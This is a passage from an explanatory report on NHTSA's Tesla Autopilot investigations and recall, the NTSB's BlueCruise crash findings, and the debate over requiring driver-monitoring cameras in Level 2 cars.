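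NHTSA also argued that the name "Autopilot" suggests the driver is not in control and may encourage drivers to trust the system too much, while other manufacturers generally use words such as "assist" or "team". In 2017 the agency had treated the name as outside the scope of its investigation. The argument is plausible, but the annex includes no test of how the name affects drivers.

### Tesla's objection and the missing crash data

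Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) states that the company agreed to a voluntary recall to resolve the investigation, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". It describes the driver as the operator of the vehicle, responsible for keeping hands on the wheel and intervening when necessary. Tesla concedes that, in certain circumstances, Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse".

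NHTSA's closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), describes the agency's analysis as aligned with Tesla's conclusion. Both agreed that the controls could be insufficient, but NHTSA also found that the gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do had led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes.

NHTSA also acknowledges that nobody knows how often cars crash with Autopilot on. Tesla learns of many crashes through wireless data from the car, but the car needs a mobile signal and an undamaged antenna to send it. The company mostly receives data when an airbag or similar device fires, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to police. Most other manufacturers rely on customers to report crashes, so their counts may be even less complete.

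A simple comparison of crash rates could therefore make Tesla look worse because it learns of more of its crashes than other carmakers do. NHTSA says the difference in reporting does not fully explain the gap, and that it relied on the circumstances of individual crashes instead. The missing data also weaken Tesla's published safety statistics, which typically count only crashes in which these devices fired.

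### Did the driver research influence the investigations?

The clearest documented link is in the 2017 closing report, where NHTSA cites a 2014 agency report, subtitled *Concepts of Operation*, for four design recommendations: tell drivers about the system's limits, monitor their engagement, minimise mode confusion, and consider restricting use on unsuitable roads. The 2014 report shares its main title with the 2015 test-track report and presumably comes from the same project, but NHTSA does not cite the 2015 results.

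NHTSA also cited a 2012 General Motors study of drivers' gaze to support its view that most distractions last three seconds or less when speed and steering are automated. The study probably helped Tesla, because it made the seven-second distraction in Florida seem exceptional.

The documents from the later investigation are less specific about the research NHTSA used. The agency writes in the closing summary that it used assessments by its own human factors experts and "reviews of related publications" on partial automation, but it does not identify the publications. It cites none of the three Virginia Tech driver studies in the upgrade summary, the closing summary or the annex.

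Its letters to Tesla do not cite them either. NHTSA (2021) asked how Tesla detected inattention, how long drivers could go without touching the wheel, and what happened if they ignored the prompts. NHTSA (2022) then asked for the evidence behind those intervals, including every study Tesla had considered. The 2015 experiment on prompt timing would naturally raise these questions, but any influence on the letters is inferred. In both letters, the agency took its technical definitions from SAE International's standard.

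The 2021 study may also be relevant to the criticism of Autopilot's name, although NHTSA does not make this connection. Drivers in the study whose training had raised their expectations took their hands off the wheel more often, and a name might have a similar effect.

NHTSA's published case for a defect is based on crash data and the comparison with other cars. The agency's experts probably knew of the studies it had paid for, but NHTSA never mentions the 2018 finding that drivers on public roads supervised the automation fairly well. It would have had to explain that finding if the studies had been central to its case.

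### The recall and whether it worked

Recall 23V-838, filed on 12 December 2023, covered 2,031,220 vehicles. Tesla delivered the remedy as a software update, and NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 98.8% of the vehicles had it by the end of 2025. In a letter to the company, NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), the agency lists five changes:

- Drivers could choose to switch on Autopilot with a single pull of the stalk. With this setting, accidentally overriding the steering also cancels the cruise control, so the car slows noticeably.
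- The car monitored drivers more strictly as they approached traffic lights and similar controls off the highway.
- The car increased its monitoring just after the driver switched on Autopilot.
- Drivers lost Autopilot for a week after the system had forced them out of it three or five times, depending on whether a cabin camera was available.
- On the Model 3 and Model Y, the prompts became larger and moved closer to the driver's line of sight.

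The week-long suspension is a much stronger penalty than the one introduced in 2016, which lasted only until the end of the drive. But it affects only drivers the monitor flags, and the crash reviews had found drivers who met the monitor's requirements without responding to the road.

On the day it closed EA22-002, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ24-009, to examine whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) and the letter give its reasons. The agency knew of 20 crashes in cars with the update: nine frontal collisions, six losses of grip and five accidental steering overrides. When its engineers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference in when the prompts began under the old and new software. The single-pull setting was optional on cars already on the road, and drivers could turn it off, even while driving.

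The twenty crashes after the update show that it did not eliminate the problem, but they are weak evidence of how much it helped. NHTSA had no matching mileage data and called the analysis preliminary. The camera test provides more direct evidence, at least for drivers the camera cannot see. NHTSA also asked Tesla whether it had tested each change with human participants and whether it had estimated how many crashes the change would prevent.

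Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies automated vehicle safety, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried "to do the least possible remedy" and that a weak response from NHTSA would encourage other carmakers to do the same.

The query still appeared to be open in early December 2026, more than two and a half years after it began and well past the usual length of an investigation, with no published decision on whether the remedy was adequate. The agency had also opened separate investigations into Full Self-Driving, which likewise requires an attentive driver.

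On 10 September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat from Illinois, sent a letter urging the Department of Transportation to act over Tesla drivers who appeared to be asleep. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that the letter cited 43 videos identified by NBC News, 17 from 2026. The videos do not establish how common the behaviour is, and the letter concerned both Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. Krishnamoorthi asked whether NHTSA had evaluated Tesla's safeguards when something blocks the cabin camera or drivers use sunglasses or hats to interfere with it. NHTSA engineers had tested prompts with the camera covered more than two years earlier, and Tesla had told the agency before 2017 that it had considered drivers falling asleep.

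## Research on driver monitoring and the case for requiring it

The Tesla investigations exposed the weakness of monitoring drivers mainly by sensing their hands on the wheel. A camera pointed at the driver's face seems the obvious improvement, and US accident investigators want NHTSA to require monitoring that detects whether a driver is watching the road. Whether this would prevent crashes depends on what a camera can measure and how drivers respond when prompted to look up.

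### What the 2024 review found

Prendez, Brown and colleagues reviewed driver monitoring systems for NHTSA in *Assessment of Driver Monitoring Systems for Alcohol Impairment Detection and Level 2* (2024). For the Level 2 part, they surveyed research on distraction and drowsiness, compared six systems on sale, and held eight interviews with carmakers and one with a non-profit scientific organisation.

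The systems mainly checked whether drivers had their hands on the wheel or their eyes on the road, and the researchers call both "imperfect proxy metrics" for whether a driver is ready to take over. Gaze is the more direct measure, but in test-track experiments by Victor and colleagues (2018), drivers with their eyes on the road and hands on the wheel frequently failed to respond promptly to a threat. In a simulator study by He and colleagues (2011), people whose minds were wandering still looked ahead, but at a narrower part of the road. A monitor that checks only whether the eyes point forward would miss this inattention, which analysing eye movements over time might detect.

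Drivers can also take the wheel quickly without understanding the traffic. Zeeb and colleagues (2016) found that drivers took over almost as fast after writing an email, reading news or watching a video as after doing nothing, but those who had been reading or watching then strayed 8 to 9 centimetres further from their line.

The people interviewed described more practical problems. A change in steering may come from a tired driver or a side wind. Cameras have trouble in some kinds of light, or when something covers part of the face.

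Prendez and colleagues used only public information and conducted the interviews in 2021, three years before the report came out. They did not test any monitor or examine how its software triggers prompts. The review is therefore more useful for learning what monitors measure than for judging how well any particular one works.

### Why steering reveals little when the car steers itself

In ordinary driving, steering is one of the best clues to a driver's condition. Forsman and colleagues (2013) found that 87 measures of drowsiness from simulated drives mostly reflected how much the steering varied and how much the car wandered in its lane. Variation in steering reliably predicted even moderate drowsiness. NHTSA's DrIIVE research on detecting impaired drivers also used steering and lane-keeping signals.

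Steering and lane position can reveal drowsiness when the driver is steering. A drowsy driver lets the car drift, notices late and corrects sharply. With lane centring on, the software corrects the drift first, so these signals mostly reflect its actions, and an alert driver and a sleeping one could produce nearly the same data. Prendez and colleagues call steering measures "uninformative" when lane centring is on and recommend measuring the driver's own behaviour, such as the share of time the eyelids cover the pupils.

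In Ford's cars, driver monitoring can miss drowsiness while the automation is steering. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), Ford detects drowsiness from variation in steering, which works only when the driver is steering. The camera that monitors drivers during automation detects distraction, but Ford did not design it to detect drowsiness or impairment. Supervising automation may also make people sleepy. In an on-road experiment by Jarosch and colleagues (2019), people became drowsy faster during a monotonous monitoring task than when they could choose an activity such as watching videos.

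### The BlueCruise crashes

BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved motorways while a camera on the steering column tracks their eyes and head. If a driver looks away from the road for five continuous seconds, the car issues an attention prompt. Further prompts add sound and vibration, and if the driver still does not look up, the car brakes. In the version the NTSB examined, a forward glance of 0.2 seconds restarted the five-second count.

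On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a stationary Honda at about 75 miles per hour in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked. Ford had designed the cruise control not to respond to stationary vehicles at that speed, because its sensors might mistake a sign or bridge for a car. The owner's manual did not specifically mention this. Automatic emergency braking was on but did not activate, so avoiding the crash depended on the driver.

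The driver was following navigation directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds, as the car travelled about 167 metres, the driver looked at the central screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.0 and the road for 0.2. Each look at the screen was shorter than the two-second maximum that NHTSA recommends to designers of in-car devices, but the driver looked at the road for only one second in total. The monitor rated the driver attentive, with medium to high confidence.

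The car did issue prompts 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, each after the driver had looked away for at least five seconds. Within three seconds of the second prompt, the driver was looking at the screen again. The NTSB concentrates on the glances the monitor failed to add up, but the short-lived effect of the prompts seems just as important. Drivers in the 2015 test-track experiment behaved similarly, sometimes putting off responding until they had finished a task.

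A stricter monitor might not have warned the driver in time. Euro NCAP, a European car-safety rating programme, expects a prompt after the driver has looked away for three seconds, or for a total of ten seconds within any thirty. Only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver looked away for at least five seconds before the second prompt and for four of the last five seconds, which makes at least nine seconds against a limit of ten. The driver may have exceeded the limit in the unrecorded seconds between, and earlier glances might also have counted, but only if the driver had not looked at the road for two seconds in the meantime. The three-second rule would have triggered the second prompt two seconds earlier.

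The other crash happened in Philadelphia on 3 March 2024, when a Mach-E using BlueCruise hit stopped vehicles at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, killing two people. The monitor recorded the driver looking towards the windscreen throughout the last five seconds. But an image from the camera showed an object in the driver's hand, which the NTSB concluded was probably a phone. When its investigators had a person in another Mach-E look at a phone held in line with the road, the monitor consistently recorded the person as looking at the road. The camera faced the driver and could not see what was between the driver and the windscreen, so changing the timing of the prompts would not help.

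The Philadelphia crash is a less clear test of monitoring because the driver was also speeding and impaired by alcohol. A monitor that detected the phone might have prompted the driver, but it would not have made them fit to respond. In both crashes, however, another driver had steered around the stopped vehicles moments earlier, although the one in Philadelphia then lost control and hit a barrier. The NTSB concluded that both Ford drivers had adequate opportunity to see the hazard and react.

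Ford has said that BlueCruise is not fully autonomous and monitors drivers to make sure they pay attention, according to Newsday. Both statements are true of the cars that crashed. The NTSB considers Ford's combination of gaze and steering-wheel monitoring an improvement on monitoring the steering wheel alone.

NHTSA opened its own investigation in April 2024 and upgraded it in January 2025. In its summary of the upgrade, *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), the agency estimated that the investigation covered 129,222 Mach-Es. It had identified two more frontal collisions involving these cars, along with reports from drivers who had to brake hard because the car did not slow for stopped or slow traffic. The investigation concerns both the limits of the car's sensors and drivers' ability to respond when the car reaches those limits.

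In a June 2025 letter to Ford, *Information Request ID EA25001-01*, NHTSA asked how well customers' expectations matched what BlueCruise could do, how fast drivers reacted with and without their hands on the wheel, and what misuse Ford had considered. It also asked how the design kept drivers engaged when the monitor was not issuing prompts. The investigation was still open shortly before the NTSB's March 2026 hearing, according to CBT News' *NTSB to hold hearing on BlueCruise crashes*, and there is no sign that NHTSA has closed it since.

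### The case for a requirement

The NTSB has been asking for better driver monitoring since 2017, when it urged carmakers to find a more effective way to measure engagement than force on the steering wheel. In 2020 it asked NHTSA to develop performance standards with SAE International and then require monitors that met them. NHTSA later told the NTSB that SAE had shown little interest, but that NHTSA had enough expertise to write the standards alone.

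In March 2026 the Board replaced those requests with a more specific one. It recommended that NHTSA require every new passenger vehicle capable of Level 2 automation to have a monitor that can:

- warn drivers about short glances away that add up over time
- distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object in front of it
- issue prompts at intervals that keep the time spent looking away to a minimum.

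It asked Ford to make the same changes in its new vehicles.

The Board mainly argues that the same failure keeps recurring. In each of its earlier investigations of Level 2 crashes, it found that the probable cause included inattention from over-trust. It also cites field studies in which drivers using Level 2 did more non-driving tasks or looked away for longer. *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, a UK government review of 59 studies, reports lower attention with Level 2 than in manual driving. These findings conflict with NHTSA's reassuring 2018 road study, perhaps because the cars in that study needed the driver's help so often.

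A requirement is feasible in some form. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The NTSB cites these rules, along with test procedures from Euro NCAP and a US insurance-industry institute, as evidence that the technology is mature. The rules and procedures are weaker evidence that a requirement prevents crashes, because the NTSB does not estimate how many crashes they have prevented.

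The Board's list also covers only detection and warning, not locking out a driver who keeps looking away, though Tesla had adopted temporary suspensions in its 2023 recall. Even with a better monitor, the San Antonio driver might have received more prompts and still gone back to the screen.

### What Congress asked for

Section 24209 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 told NHTSA to research whether driver monitoring could reduce distraction, disengagement, automation complacency and foreseeable misuse, according to the Center for Automotive Research's *A Brief Overview of the Light Vehicle Safety Provisions*. According to Open Road Law Blog's *Update on the Bipartisan Infrastructure Law* (2022), the agency had three years for the research, which means until 15 November 2024. The Center for Automotive Research gives that date as the deadline for an initial report to Congress.

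Section 24209 does not itself require monitors in cars. According to Crowell & Moring's *Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act Requires Secretary of Transportation to Issue Vehicle*, the Secretary of Transportation must begin rulemaking within two years only if the Secretary decides, based on the research, that further standards are necessary.

A different part of the law, section 24220, requires a safety standard for technology that prevents drunk and impaired driving, as MADD's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2023) describes. NHTSA has missed the deadline for that standard. The same camera might eventually help prevent impaired driving and monitor drivers using Level 2 systems, but the missed deadline applies only to the impaired-driving standard.

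NHTSA told the NTSB in July 2025 that it was still doing research in support of section 24209, eight months after the November 2024 deadline. It presented some initial results at a public meeting that November. It is unclear whether Congress has received the report. NHTSA had not proposed a rule by March 2026, when the NTSB wrote that the agency had made no regulatory progress on monitoring standards. The Congressional Research Service's July 2026 list of automation rulemakings did not include one either.

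Like any vehicle safety standard under the U.S. Code, a rule would also have to be practicable, meet a safety need and "be stated in objective terms". A requirement that drivers be "attentive" would be hard to test. It would be easier to test whether a monitor responds after a driver looks away for three seconds, but a car could pass that test even if its driver was daydreaming with eyes on the road.

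### Two planned studies

NHTSA has proposed two studies that could help it decide what to measure. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2025), published that August, describes research on how monitoring sustains engagement and handles misuse. Researchers would hold twelve online focus groups of 12 people each and ask, among other things, how people use Level 2 systems in ways their makers did not intend. Another 120 people would each drive for about 55 minutes on roads around Phoenix, Arizona. Cameras and an eye tracker would record them, and questionnaires would measure how much they trusted, accepted and understood the system.

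Combining focus groups with a supervised drive makes sense because drivers are unlikely to misuse a borrowed car in front of several cameras. But focus groups depend on people being candid, and drivers have little time to become complacent in one supervised drive straight after training. The study is better suited to comparing how drivers respond to different monitors than to showing what they will do after a year of ownership.

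The comment period ended on 6 October 2025, but NHTSA still needed White House approval before participants could start driving. Lucaites lists a project with almost the same name among the agency's current research.

The second proposal, from June 2026, compares conventional monitoring with a prototype "contextual" monitor. National Law Review's *NHTSA Initiates the Process for a Contextual Driver Monitoring System Study* (2026) explains that the conventional version uses gaze and head position, while the contextual one adds heart rate, vehicle handling and whether the driver glances at hazards. In principle, the contextual monitor could distinguish a driver checking a merging lorry from one looking at a roadside shop. Like steering, vehicle handling would be a less useful signal when the car is steering itself.

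Forty-eight people would each complete four ten-minute simulator drives with one of the two monitors while reading strings of numbers aloud from a tablet. In the last drive, they would have to brake or take some other action to avoid a collision. If NHTSA splits the participants evenly, the study would have 24 drivers per monitor, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations in response time. That is a large effect, so the study could easily miss a smaller difference that still matters.

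Participants would also rate how useful, annoying, predictable, well timed and accurate the monitors were. This study needs the same approval, and comments closed on 10 August 2026. The law firm's article links the study to the drunk-driving mandate, but it seems at least as relevant to section 24209 because it tests how drivers respond while distracted.

### Objections and replies

The car industry does not object to monitoring itself. *Driver Monitoring Principles*, from the carmakers' trade association Auto Innovators, includes monitoring as a standard feature of Level 2 systems. The harder question is whether the government should set minimum performance standards. Under voluntary principles, each company chooses its own limits, and Ford chose one that let a fifth of a second reset the count.

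False alarms are the most serious technical objection. *Review of Driver State Monitoring Technologies*, by the British transport research company TRL, reports continuing concern about high rates of false alerts. It adds that test procedures often rely on evidence from the manufacturer, with spot checks by a laboratory.

Even an accurate monitor can produce many false prompts, because drivers are attentive most of the time. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a monitor assesses the driver every 30 seconds, or 120 times an hour. The driver is inattentive in 1% of these periods. The monitor catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the attentive ones. In an average hour it would issue:

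- correct prompts: 120 × 0.01 × 0.90 = 1.08
- false prompts: 120 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 1.19

More than half the prompts would be false, even though the monitor would be right 99% of the time. Drivers might reasonably learn to ignore them. A less sensitive monitor would give fewer false prompts but miss more distraction.

In TRL's *Driver State Monitoring Technology Review*, people working in the field report that camera systems have improved greatly in two to three years, partly because of pressure from regulators and consumer ratings. This improvement supports requiring driver monitoring, but also suggests that any limits set now may soon be out of date.

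A related objection is that monitoring annoys drivers, as participants in the 2018 road study complained. Irritated drivers may try to defeat the monitor, which would undermine the purpose of requiring it. Others may switch off the automation, which is a commercial problem for the carmaker but may not be a safety problem if those drivers go back to steering and paying attention.

The privacy objection also has some merit. Ford's monitor stored an image of each driver two seconds before the crash, and one of its data programmes sends the company records of whether selected drivers are looking at the road. Drivers must agree to share data when they first activate BlueCruise, though they can opt out later and keep using it. A monitor could process images inside the car and delete them immediately. But the NTSB also wants cars to record prompts and notify manufacturers of crashes, which is understandable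 given that Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum two weeks later. A monitoring rule would therefore need to limit what data the car keeps, for how long, and who can see it.

The cost would depend on the car. Ford had already installed a camera, and changing how the system adds up glances would largely require software changes. Recognising a phone in front of the driver may require a camera in a different place. Manufacturers that monitor drivers only through the steering wheel would have to add more equipment.

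A law that names one technology could keep it in use after something better appears. A 2017 rule requiring steering-wheel sensors would have protected the method that later failed in the Tesla crashes. NHTSA could avoid this by specifying what a monitor must detect and how quickly, but not what equipment it must use. The NTSB's recommendation mostly takes this form, although in practice, telling whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone would probably require a camera.

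Consumer ratings might be easier to update than a safety standard. In 2022 NHTSA included driver monitoring in a proposed five- and ten-year plan for its car-rating programme. The NTSB replied that the systems were "far from novel technologies" and that many vehicles already had them. Ratings would reward carmakers for better monitoring but would not stop them from selling cars with poor monitors.
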